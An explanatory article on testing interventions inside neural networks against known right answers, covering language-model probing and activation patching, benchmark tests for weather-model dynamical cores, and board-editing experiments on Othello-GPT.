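# Testing language-model interventions in synthetic worlds where the right answer is known

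## Why an intervention on a language model needs a known right answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To find out how such a network arrives at its output, researchers often intervene on it by changing some of its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, during a run and observing what happens to the output. With ordinary text, nobody can independently compute what the output should be after the change. Researchers have therefore turned to testbeds, which are models and tasks they set up so that they know some fact about the right answer beforehand. These include board games, mazes and random processes with explicit rules, as well as networks whose algorithm somebody chose in advance.

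### From tokens to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this idea, according to the course notes of the Bau Lab, a university research group.

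Each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information across positions, so the vector at a pronoun can include information from a noun ten words earlier. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory, because each head reads and writes only a small part of a large vector. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that vector has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through the stream, so a researcher who overwrites it at one layer changes the input to later layers.

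Researchers also describe the whole network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that carries out a given task. Induction heads, a well-known component of such circuits, are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "the cat sat" appears early in a text and "the cat" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token after the first "cat" and raises the probability of "sat".

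### What a probe reads, and what the model uses

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. For example, they might record the activation vector at each word of several thousand sentences and train a probe to tell nouns from verbs. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

It is harder to know what else a probe's success shows. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives several reasons for caution. Probes recover a fair amount even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang checked for this by training probes on randomised labels and subtracting that score from the real one. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure and non-linear probes badly.

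Even a flawless probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses the word. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small network that takes three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Of its three hidden units, the first computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third computes z. The output copies the second unit. Given (1, 2, 3), the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit reads x + y perfectly for every input, even though that unit contributes nothing to the output.

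Evidence from real language models is mixed on whether the properties a probe can detect in a model's activations affect its predictions. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, after which the model did better on examples that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a property could make little difference to the model's predictions, even when the property was easy to probe for. Telling these two cases apart requires an intervention, because the probe's accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

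### Three ways to edit a run

The simplest edit adds a vector to the residual stream. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. They multiply the difference by a strength c and add it while the model processes another prompt. Their model continued "I hate you because" with an insult before the edit and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" after it.

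A second method uses a probe as a guide and moves the activations until the probe changes its answer. Consider "The keys that the guard carries ___ heavy." The verb belongs with "keys", but a model that treated the gap as still inside the relative clause might match it to "guard" and prefer "is". Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), trained linear probes to detect whether a word lies inside a relative clause, and then pushed the activation at the verb across the probes' dividing boundary. With a non-linear probe there is no single flat boundary to cross, and one can take small steps downhill instead:

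x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, α is the step size, and L is the probe's error against the answer the researcher wants it to give. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this rule on a model of Othello moves.

The interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run of the same model. In Millière and Buckner's example, an experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activations with the stored ones. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that the answer depends on.

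The interchange intervention can also test a hypothesis about a whole algorithm, because one can perform the same swap on the algorithm. Suppose someone proposes that a network adds three digits by first computing S = x + y and then S + z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. If one replaces S with 9, its value on the source input (4, 5, 6), and leaves z unchanged, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. A network that works this way should also return 12 when one makes the corresponding swap where it is supposed to store S. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of base and source inputs, after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) states that a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm.

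The score depends on where one looks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, build a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, coded as 0 and 1. Its hidden units are

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four input pairs right. Now suppose that H₁ stores the first input and H₂ the second. Start from (false, true) and bring in the first input from (true, true). AND should now give "true". But H₁ from the source is 0.60 and H₂ from the base is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network gives "false". The hypothesis about the algorithm was fine and the choice of location was wrong: the network stores its two inputs along directions that lie at 20 degrees to its units, and the same swap along those directions succeeds.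 Distributed alignment search, the method of the 2023 paper, finds such directions by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which one subspace of the activations stands for each variable of the algorithm and a leftover subspace takes up activity that has no bearing on behaviour.

### The missing calculation

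In the AND example, we knew the correct output after the swap. Geiger and colleagues note that the algorithm's result after a swap is known ahead of time because the algorithm is fully known, while the network's result is not. With ordinary text, we usually don't know the algorithm either.

Turner and colleagues had several ways to judge edits like the one that added "Love" minus "Hate". After adding a wedding vector, they counted wedding-related words. At the best layer, over 90 per cent of completions contained one, compared with about 2 per cent without the edit. They had GPT-3.5 rate completions on other topics, and used existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity. These measures are sensible if the aim is more talk of weddings or fewer insults, which doesn't require a theory of the correct output. They are much weaker evidence about what a vector represents. Even if the "Love" minus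 "Hate" vector represented affection and the edit changed only that, no formula or second model gives the correct probability of the word "forever" after the edit.

Even in grammar, where the correct verb form is not a matter of taste, it can be unclear how many errors an intervention should fix. Ravfogel and colleagues took sentences where the model had at first preferred the wrong form and pushed its activations towards "outside the relative clause". In up to 30 per cent of these cases, the model then preferred the correct form. Linguistic theory predicts an effect in this direction, so the result is some evidence that the intervention worked as intended. But nobody knows how many of the errors had to do with relative clauses in the first place, so nobody can say whether a perfect edit would have corrected 30 per cent of them or all of them.

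The France and Germany swap has an evident right answer, "Paris", but an intervention can produce that answer without revealing anything about countries. For example, replacing the entire vector at the last position after the last layer with the one from the France prompt will always produce "Paris", because the model then only has to convert that vector into probabilities.

A higher score can mislead even when the test has known right answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits to the parts of a model's activations that represent which language a text is in. These edits had seemed to improve the model's answers to mathematics problems posed in several languages, but the gains were largest where the model stopped replying in the language of the question. The setting with the highest accuracy produced fewer answers that were both correct and in the right language.

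Interchange intervention accuracy also depends on an assumed right answer. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models that draw conclusions from stated rules, and defines the expected answer as the one the model would give if it fully adopted the logic of the second prompt. That choice is reasonable, but it rests on the researchers' hypothesis. A low score could mean that the hypothesis is false, that the swap was made in the wrong place, or that the edit disrupted something else in the network.

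### World, algorithm and features

A testbed removes some of this uncertainty, and how much depends on what its builders know. They may know the state of the world behind the data. For example, a list of board-game moves fixes the position of every piece, and a short program can work out that position and the moves it allows, even if a researcher has altered the position. The builders may instead know the algorithm that the network carries out, because they compiled it into the weights or trained the network to follow it. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is useful because we can trust a procedure for checking circuits only if we have seen it tell true circuits from false ones, and nobody knows the true circuits in the models that people care about. Finally, the builders may know the features (the properties that the network represents) and the directions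 in its activations that stand for them.

Knowing the facts about a world does not tell us which algorithm a network uses. In the addition network, for example, we know both x + y and the correct total for any three digits. The network always gives the correct total, and a probe on its first unit always finds x + y. Suppose that, while the network processes (1, 2, 3), we replace the first unit's value with its value from (4, 5, 6). The unit changes from 3 to 9, but the output still copies the second unit, so the answer stays at 6, whereas the two-step algorithm gives 12. Over all pairs of inputs, the network and the algorithm would agree only when the first two digits have the same sum in both inputs, which is 6.7 per cent of the time. If we rewire the output to add the first and third units instead, the hidden units, the probe's accuracy and the answer to every sum stay the same, but the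 same swap now gives 12.

Geiger and colleagues (2021) used pairs of English sentences labelled by an explicit logical procedure, so they knew the correct label for each pair and every intermediate step towards it. A model based on BERT, an earlier transformer, labelled 88 per cent of the test pairs correctly, but this did not show whether it used the same steps. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that the model followed the procedure only in part.

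A match with an algorithm also doesn't settle what the features are. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. They found a place in the network that behaved like a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". It did so in every swap, giving an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Closer analysis showed that the activations there held the identities of the two words side by side, with no separate record of the relation between them.

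Features are also the hardest of the three to supply in advance. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The sum can come close to the original activations even if the model doesn't use those directions. Gupta and colleagues point out that networks with known circuits should be a good test for such tools, which should recover the values the circuit computes. They did not run that test on their own networks. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions, but each of their networks performs a single task and so has too few features to show it.

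## How weather models are tested against exact and reference solutions

Weather modellers can compare a forecast with the weather that follows, but they can't tell from a bad forecast alone which part of the model went wrong. The starting data may have been poor, or the model may represent clouds badly or solve the equations of air motion inaccurately. To test how well a model solves these equations, modellers run its dynamical core, the part that computes how the air moves, on artificial atmospheres. For some of these, a formula gives the correct answer. For others, modellers compare several solvers at high resolution, and sometimes they have only a theory that predicts the general shape of the result.

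### Flows with an exact solution

The simplest of these atmospheres is a single thin layer of fluid on a rotating sphere. The shallow-water equations describe how its depth and winds change. They leave out clouds, heat and vertical structure, but they keep the main difficulties of computing horizontal motion on a globe. *A Standard Test Set for Numerical Approximations to the Shallow Water Equations* (Williamson, Drake and colleagues, 1991) proposed seven test cases in rough order of difficulty. Later modellers usually cite the 1992 journal version.

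In the first case, a fixed wind carries a smooth hill of fluid once around the globe. E3SM's *Shallow Water Test Case 1*, a documentation page from a climate-modelling project, gives the height of the hill at a distance r from its centre as

h = (h₀/2)(1 + cos(πr/R)) for r < R, and h = 0 farther out,

where h₀ is 1,000 metres and R is a third of the Earth's radius. The wind, which reaches about 40 metres per second, turns the whole pattern like a rigid body. The hill therefore keeps its shape and arrives back at its starting point after 12 days, so the correct final field is the initial field. Testers send the hill along the equator, over the poles, and at a slight angle to each of these routes. As E3SM notes, many dynamical cores have had trouble near the poles, where the cells of an ordinary latitude–longitude grid become very narrow.

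Williamson and colleagues measure the error with several formulas, of which the most widely used is

l₂ = √( I[(h − h_T)²] ) / √( I[h_T²] ).

Here h is the height that the solver computes, h_T is the true height, and I is an average over the sphere. If every height is 1 per cent too low, l₂ is 0.01. If the solver loses the hill, l₂ is 1. If it keeps the hill's exact shape but moves it so far that it doesn't overlap the true hill, l₂ is √2, or about 1.41, a larger error than if it had lost the hill. A tester can't tell from l₂ alone what kind of mistake the solver made, so the test set also calls for maps of the error and the largest error at any point.

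The second case is a wind that blows steadily from west to east around the whole globe. In its simplest orientation the wind speed at latitude θ is u₀ cos θ, and the depth h of the fluid follows from

gh = gh₀ − (aΩu₀ + u₀²/2) sin² θ,

where g is gravity, a is the Earth's radius, Ω is its rate of rotation and h₀ is now the depth at the equator. With the prescribed values, the depth falls from about 3,000 metres at the equator to about 1,100 at the poles. This slope pushes the fluid towards the poles. The rotation of the Earth deflects the wind towards the equator, and together with a small effect from the curvature of the wind's path this exactly cancels the push. Nothing accelerates, so the true state at any later time is the state at the start. Every departure from it is an error, and a tester can see the error without calculating anything else.

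Williamson and colleagues also ask testers to run this case at three resolutions and estimate how fast the error falls. An error that shrinks towards zero on finer grids comes from the coarseness of the grid, but one that levels off above zero suggests that the program is solving slightly different equations.

Steady flows are a poor imitation of weather, but few exact solutions exist for flows that change realistically. For their fourth test case, Williamson and colleagues therefore chose the flow first, a jet stream carrying a low-pressure system around the globe, and then calculated the extra forces that would make it an exact solution of the equations. A solver given those forces should reproduce the flow. However, the fluid no longer moves freely, because the added forces hold it to the chosen path.

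### Reference solutions for a growing storm

Mid-latitude storms begin as small disturbances on a jet stream and grow by drawing energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. Jablonowski and Williamson (2006), in *A baroclinic instability test case for atmospheric model dynamical cores*, designed a test around such a storm for full three-dimensional cores. Only the first of the test's two parts has an exact solution.

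The first part starts from an atmosphere with a westerly jet of up to 35 metres per second in each hemisphere. Formulas give the wind and temperature everywhere, and in the exact solution nothing changes over time. Jablonowski and Williamson ran four cores from this state for 30 days. Two kept the flow identical at all longitudes to within the computer's precision. GME, the German Weather Service's core, uses a grid of triangles built from an icosahedron. It developed a pattern of five waves around the globe, and the steady flow visibly broke down after several days. Because the correct answer contains no waves, Jablonowski and Williamson could trace the pattern to the five-fold variation in the spacing of GME's grid. They judged the fault fairly unimportant in practice because the real atmosphere never flows so evenly.

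For the second part, Jablonowski and Williamson added a gust of at most 1 metre per second, centred on a point at 40 degrees north. The jet is unstable, so the disturbance grows. It is barely visible on day 4, has produced strong high- and low-pressure systems by day 8, and begins to break after day 9. Nobody has a formula for this growing wave, so they used the same four cores to construct a reference solution for the first ten days.

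The cores compute the motion of the air in different ways. Three come from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Two of these represent the atmosphere as a sum of smooth waves, and one of the two also traces each parcel of air back to where it came from. The third calculates the flow of air between boxes. GME uses differences between neighbouring points. For each pair of cores, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square difference in surface pressure as the wave grew, both between runs at the same resolution, for the highest and second-highest resolutions, and between runs at one of these resolutions and runs at the other. They took the largest difference at each moment as the uncertainty of the reference.

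As the resolution of each core increased, its solutions kept getting closer to its own finest run, but the differences between cores stopped shrinking. The cores were converging on slightly different answers, which testing a single core would not have revealed. Jablonowski and Williamson think the most likely reason is that the cores treat the initial gust differently, so that slightly different amounts of it go into the growing wave. They warn against taking a reference from one model alone, because the agreement among its own runs would make the reference look more certain than it is.

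A solver is good enough when it matches the reference to within this uncertainty. The two wave-based cores did so at a grid spacing of about 156 kilometres, but not at 313. GME needed roughly 60 kilometres. At still finer resolutions the test can no longer rank the solvers, because they differ by less than the uncertainty. The reference is also useful for only a limited time, because the spread between the cores widens noticeably from day 12, and by about day 25 two solutions are no more alike than two randomly chosen states of this atmosphere.

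Galewsky, Scott and Polvani (2004), in *An initial-value problem for testing numerical models of the global shallow-water equations*, had already tried to obtain a more precise reference solution for the simpler, single-layer atmosphere. They added a 120-metre-high bump to a fluid layer with an unstable jet of 80 metres per second, and the jet rolled up into vortices within six days. They then refined the grid until maps of the solution stopped changing, which they call numerical convergence.

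At first this failed because, without friction, the jet formed ever-sharper boundaries between regions of different spin, and the maps at four successive resolutions all looked different. The researchers then added a diffusion term to the equations, which smooths out the finest features. The map at their highest resolution became identical to the one at half that resolution and nearly identical to the one at a quarter. They kept the strength of the diffusion the same on every grid. Modellers often reduce it as the grid gets finer, but that would have changed the equations from one run to the next, so the runs would have had no common solution to converge on.

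The added diffusion makes the reference reproducible but removes small features that matter in real weather. Scott, Harris and Polvani later returned to the problem in *A testcase for the inviscid shallow water equations on the sphere*, using no fixed diffusion and much finer grids, with spacing down to about 5 kilometres. Their solution converged to a tolerance of half a per cent for the first five days. Two solvers with different numerical methods and grid shapes produced maps that overlap exactly.

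### Known physics without a known number

A newer kind of weather model uses a neural network to predict the next state of the atmosphere instead of solving the equations of motion. Pangu-Weather, for example, learned to do this from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Its forecasts rival those of the operational centres, but their accuracy doesn't settle whether it has learned how the atmosphere works or only which patterns tend to follow which.

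Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, investigated this with four experiments whose outcomes are well known from theory and observation. They started each run from a seasonal average of the atmosphere, which is smoother than any single state in the training data, and disturbed it in one region. Left alone, Pangu-Weather would change even the undisturbed average, so they corrected every step:

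x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

N is one step of Pangu-Weather and x̄ is the average state. The bracket is the change that the network would make to x̄ in one step, and f is a heating term, which is zero in three of the experiments. If a run starts at x̄ with f at zero, the atmosphere stays at x̄, so any later change must come from the disturbance. The steady flows offer the same advantage, but here the correction forces the atmosphere to stay at x̄, so this stability is not evidence of the network's skill.

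In the first experiment, Hakim and Masanam warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. Over 20 days, a chain of high- and low-pressure anomalies spread from the heated region into both hemispheres and was stronger in the winter hemisphere, as theory predicts. The second experiment began with a trough of low pressure about five kilometres above the western North Pacific. Within two days a surface storm formed to its east, and by day 4 the trough was almost directly above the storm, as it is in a mature storm.

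The third experiment is perhaps the most informative, because it starts from a state that rarely occurs outside the tropics. The researchers lowered the pressure field at one level by the equivalent of 100 metres of height, without changing the winds or temperatures. Air should first rush towards the low, and then the Earth's rotation should turn it until it blows around the low. In Pangu-Weather, the disturbed winds reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, still heading inwards but turning clockwise. After six hours they blew nearly parallel to the contours, and the depth of the low had shrunk from 100 metres to 58. This is about the timescale physics predicts, since the swing of a free pendulum at that latitude takes around nine hours to make a quarter turn.

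In the last experiment, the researchers placed weak lows of varying depth in the subtropical Atlantic. Lows shallower than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while deeper ones quickly grew into hurricanes. When they repeated one of the deeper cases with all moisture removed, the storm died away.

Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance in Pangu-Weather to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the network's training prevents it. That didn't happen, which is evidence that the network has learned something about how disturbances travel. They describe the results as "qualitatively, if not quantitatively" consistent with theory, and the experiments can't support a stronger claim. Theory predicts that the wind should turn clockwise within hours, but it doesn't give a correct wind speed for hour three in this particular atmosphere, so there is no error to calculate and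 no threshold for failure. The researchers also chose the experiments subjectively and did not run the same ones in a physics-based model. They suggest that someone do so to see whether Pangu-Weather's solutions fall within the spread of such models, which would make this a test like the one with the four cores.

Checking a learned model against more physical laws, such as conservation of energy or the balance between wind and pressure, may not close the gap. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*. They distinguish physical consistency, which means obeying a chosen set of laws, from dynamical fidelity, which means evolving as the real system does. For example, a simulated pendulum can conserve energy perfectly and still swing too fast. More generally, any short list of laws allows a range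 of possible dynamics. Adding a law can only narrow that range, and what remains may still be far from the truth unless the laws together determine the dynamics completely.

Lassen and colleagues propose testing particular relationships instead. They selected 772 dates in ERA5 on which a standard index of winter circulation around the North Pole was near neutral. They then searched for earlier conditions, such as the strength of large atmospheric waves, that predicted how the index changed next. Of more than four million combinations, they kept 672 that held across different winters, and they fixed this list before testing any forecasting model.

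Three neural weather models then made forecasts from the same dates. FengWu had the smallest errors in temperature and wind at every forecast length. Over days 6 to 10, its average temperature error was 1.76 degrees, against 2.17 for Pangu-Weather and 2.29 for GraphCast. However, Pangu-Weather best preserved the relationships found in ERA5, which describe how the circulation develops. Its average error in the expected value of the index was 0.09, against 0.15 for FengWu and 0.17 for GraphCast.

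These figures are weaker evidence than an error measured against an exact solution. Lassen and colleagues treat ERA5 as a reference, not as the truth, and the relationships are predictive but not necessarily causal. Some relationships also depend on up to 30 days of earlier weather, most of which the networks do not receive, so a network can miss one for lack of information. All three networks have this limitation, so it does not readily explain why one did better than the others.

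### A simulated atmosphere as the truth

Forecasters also need to test data assimilation, the procedure they use before each forecast to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere from scattered measurements. They cannot check the estimate directly, because nobody knows the true temperature at every point between the instruments.

An observing-system simulation experiment avoids this problem by replacing the atmosphere with a simulation. Researchers run a detailed model for weeks or months and treat the result, called the nature run, as the truth. They read off the values that satellites, balloons and ground stations would have measured, and add realistic instrument errors. They then give only these artificial measurements to the estimation method and compare its estimate with the nature run. For example, if the nature run has a temperature of 12.0 degrees at a point over the ocean,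 a simulated satellite measures 12.6, and the method estimates 12.2, then the method's error is exactly 0.2 degrees. Researchers can calculate the error at every other point too, including those that no instrument observed. This lets them estimate how much a proposed satellite would help before anyone builds it.

The nature run must resemble real weather closely enough that a method that works on it will probably work on the real atmosphere too, but it doesn't have to match the weather on any actual date. The experiment can't show whether the resemblance is close enough. It also provides little evidence about whether the model that generated the nature run is right, because that model supplies the answers. Researchers also try to use a different model inside the estimation method. If they use the same model for both, the method's assumptions about how air moves are automatically correct,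 and the results look better than they would with the real atmosphere.

### What a good reference needs

In all of these tests, the right answer must come from something other than the program being tested. A formula meets this condition best. Reference solutions vary in how independent they are. Galewsky and colleagues guarded against programming errors by recomputing their solution with a second program that another group had written separately. However, both programs used the same type of numerical method, and the researchers acknowledge that a different method would have been better. Even the four cores of Jablonowski and Williamson could share a mistake, and the spread among their results would then understate the true error.

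A solver can converge to the wrong solution, so its results also need to be checked against an independent answer. Scott and colleagues showed this by deliberately setting the Earth's radius to 6,390 kilometres instead of 6,371. The solver still converged, but comparing the result with their reference values revealed the error. The eddy energy, for instance, came out at 79.9 square metres per second squared, while the reference value is 81.14 ± 0.05. An error of 0.3 per cent in one constant would be very hard to find by looking at weather maps, but the test detects it because the reference value's uncertainty is stated and very small.

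Global error measures can miss local errors. In the frictionless runs of Galewsky and colleagues, the l₂ error of the wind stayed almost flat at the finer resolutions while the maps were visibly noisy, because averaging over the globe smooths the noise away. Scott and colleagues found that the total energy of the eddies seemed to have converged on a grid where many small features were still plainly wrong. They recommend also tracking the maximum of potential vorticity, a quantity that combines the spin of the fluid with its depth. Each parcel of frictionless fluid keeps its potential vorticity, so the maximum must stay at its initial value, which is known exactly even though no formula gives the rest of the solution.

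A reference solution can also turn out to be worse than expected. For the last three of their seven cases, Williamson and colleagues had no formula for the solution and relied on high-resolution runs, which they wanted confirmed by at least one other numerical method. Galewsky and colleagues list the problems that emerged over the following decade. In the fifth case, wind blows over a mountain with a sharp point, and some solvers produce spurious ripples around the mountain. The sixth case follows a large wave that proved to be unstable, so small errors in the solver are enough to break it up. The details of the break-up depend on how much the solver smooths the flow, so a solver that disagreed with the published answer on those details was not necessarily worse.

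Williamson and colleagues call their tests "necessary conditions only". A solver has to do about as well on them as the accepted methods before anyone uses it in a full model of the atmosphere. The shallow-water equations leave out clouds, rain and heating, so the tests don't measure how well a solver handles these processes. A solver that passes goes on to further tests inside a full model.

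## Othello: editing a board whose legal moves can be computed

In Othello, the moves played so far determine the colour of every disc, and the discs determine which moves are legal next. Li and colleagues could therefore change a disc on the board stored in the activations of their network, Othello-GPT, and compute which moves it should then predict. Most later work on the game uses Othello-GPT or close copies of it.

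### A model trained on moves alone

Othello uses an 8 × 8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, Black has D4 and E5, and White has D5 and E4. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A disc can change colour many times, but it never leaves its square.

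Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and wrote each one as a list of squares. They trained an 8-layer transformer to predict the next square. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. They did not give it the rules, the shape of the board or the colours of the discs. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

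To check whether the network had simply memorised games, they trained a second network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. The second network's top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time on games missing from its training data.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves, but its colour depends on every later capture. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent at every layer. On a network with random weights, the error rate was about 27 per cent, so training the network seemed to have added little. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer. On the random network they failed about a quarter of the time, which suggests that the probes were not themselves computing the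 board from traces of the moves.

### Recolouring one disc

Each test starts from a partial game, a target square and a new state for that square. Li and colleagues take the activation vector after layer 4 at the last position in the list, where the network predicts the next move. They apply the gradient rule described earlier to this vector until the probe outputs the new state. They then run the next layer, edit its output the same way, and continue up to layer 8.

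A single edit would not be enough, because the vectors at earlier positions still hold information about the original board, and attention heads copy it forward. In one case, a disc recoloured after layer 5 had returned to its old colour after layer 6. Starting the edits too early also fails, because the first layers have not yet computed the board. If the edits start too late, the probe decodes the new board, but too few layers remain to compute its legal moves.

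To compute the score, Li and colleagues take the network's N most probable squares, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They then count the illegal squares in that set plus the legal squares missing from it.

Suppose that Black opens with F4. This traps the white disc on E4 against D4 and turns it black, which gives the following position in the middle of the board:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
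|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | | | |
| **D** | | Black | White | |
| **E** | | Black | Black | |
| **F** | | Black | | |
| **G** | | | | |

White has one disc, on D5, and can play D3, F3 or F5. If an edit recolours E4 from black to white, F3 becomes illegal because the disc it would have trapped is now White's. The white disc on E4 also lets White trap D4 by playing C4, E5 by playing E6, and F4 by playing G4. D3 and F5 remain legal, so the correct set of moves is C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4.

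An unedited network still predicts moves for the original board. Its three most probable squares will be D3, F3 and F5, and two squares with almost no probability will fill the rest of the top five. If neither of those two happens to be C4, E6 or G4, the top five includes three illegal squares and leaves out three legal ones, for a score of 6. If both happen to be among them, the score is only 2. Every illegal square in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so each adds two errors to the score.

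Li and colleagues ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could reach the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Since errors come in pairs, at most about 60 of the reachable boards and 30 of the unreachable ones had any errors after the edit.

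These are strong results, but the score measures only the part of the board that affects the next move. The edits changed the set of legal moves by an average of just 2.12 squares, and some changes to the board don't affect it at all. In the position above, erasing the disc on F4 leaves White with the same three moves, so a network unaffected by the edit would get a perfect score. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) similarly reports that when Othello models were tested on extrapolating to new tasks and the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves still often matched those of the true board. The models often recovered only as much of the board as they needed to find the next moves.

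The score also doesn't reflect the exact probabilities. Because the training games consist of random moves, an ideal network would give every legal move the same probability, which is one fifth after the edit to E4. A network could rank the five legal squares highest and still give C4 a much lower probability than D3. Li and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from an equal split, and the edits reduced that distance.

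### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated, non-linear form. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent at the best layer, slightly higher than the non-linear probes had achieved with the black and white labels.

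Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let s be +1 for a disc belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when s × t = 1 and white when s × t = −1. If the network stores s and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but only a non-linear probe can multiply them. A linear probe for black and white can still recognise empty squares. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that found them all and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy Nanda and colleagues measured.

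In hindsight the code makes sense, because the rules are the same for both players and the network has to predict moves for each in turn. But the researchers had to discover it, because knowing the colour of every disc did not tell them how the network represented them. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network when choosing what to probe for. Without the second set of labels, the experiment would have supported a false conclusion about the form of the representation, even though every label was correct.

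The new encoding also makes editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. Over 1,000 cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

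Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also tested the code by changing whose turn it was. If the network describes discs relative to the player about to move, this change should swap "mine" and "yours" across the whole board. Baldwin trained a similar network and a probe for the next colour to play, then reversed that colour after the first layer. In later layers, the probes showed that the board had largely, though not perfectly, swapped. In one example, the edited network gave high probability to nearly all the legal moves and to two illegal ones.

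Even with the right code, an edit can change more than the researcher intended. Baldwin recoloured the corner disc A1 in a position where this should not have affected the legal moves. Because the directions for A1 and its neighbour B2 overlapped, the probe then read B2 as recoloured too, and the network gave too little probability to the legal move B4. Its prediction was correct for the board that the probe read after the edit. Li and colleagues had penalised changes to other squares to prevent such side effects, but saw no clear improvement.

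A network might also hold several copies of the board, so an edit to one could leave the others unchanged. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for this after the sixth layer in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. A linear probe there was 99.4 per cent accurate. They removed the directions it used for a square and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, no better than chance with three possible answers. This rules out a second linear copy at that point in the network, but not a non-linear one.

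### Where the network uses the board

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time to investigate where the stored board affects the next move. They chose two possible next moves in a game, gave the network one of them, and edited its activations to match the board that the other would have produced. They then compared the network's scores for every square with its scores in an unedited run where it received the other move, so the standard was the network's own behaviour rather than the rules of Othello.

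The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although probes there decoded the board with 99.5 per cent accuracy. The network has probably already computed the legal moves from the board by that stage.

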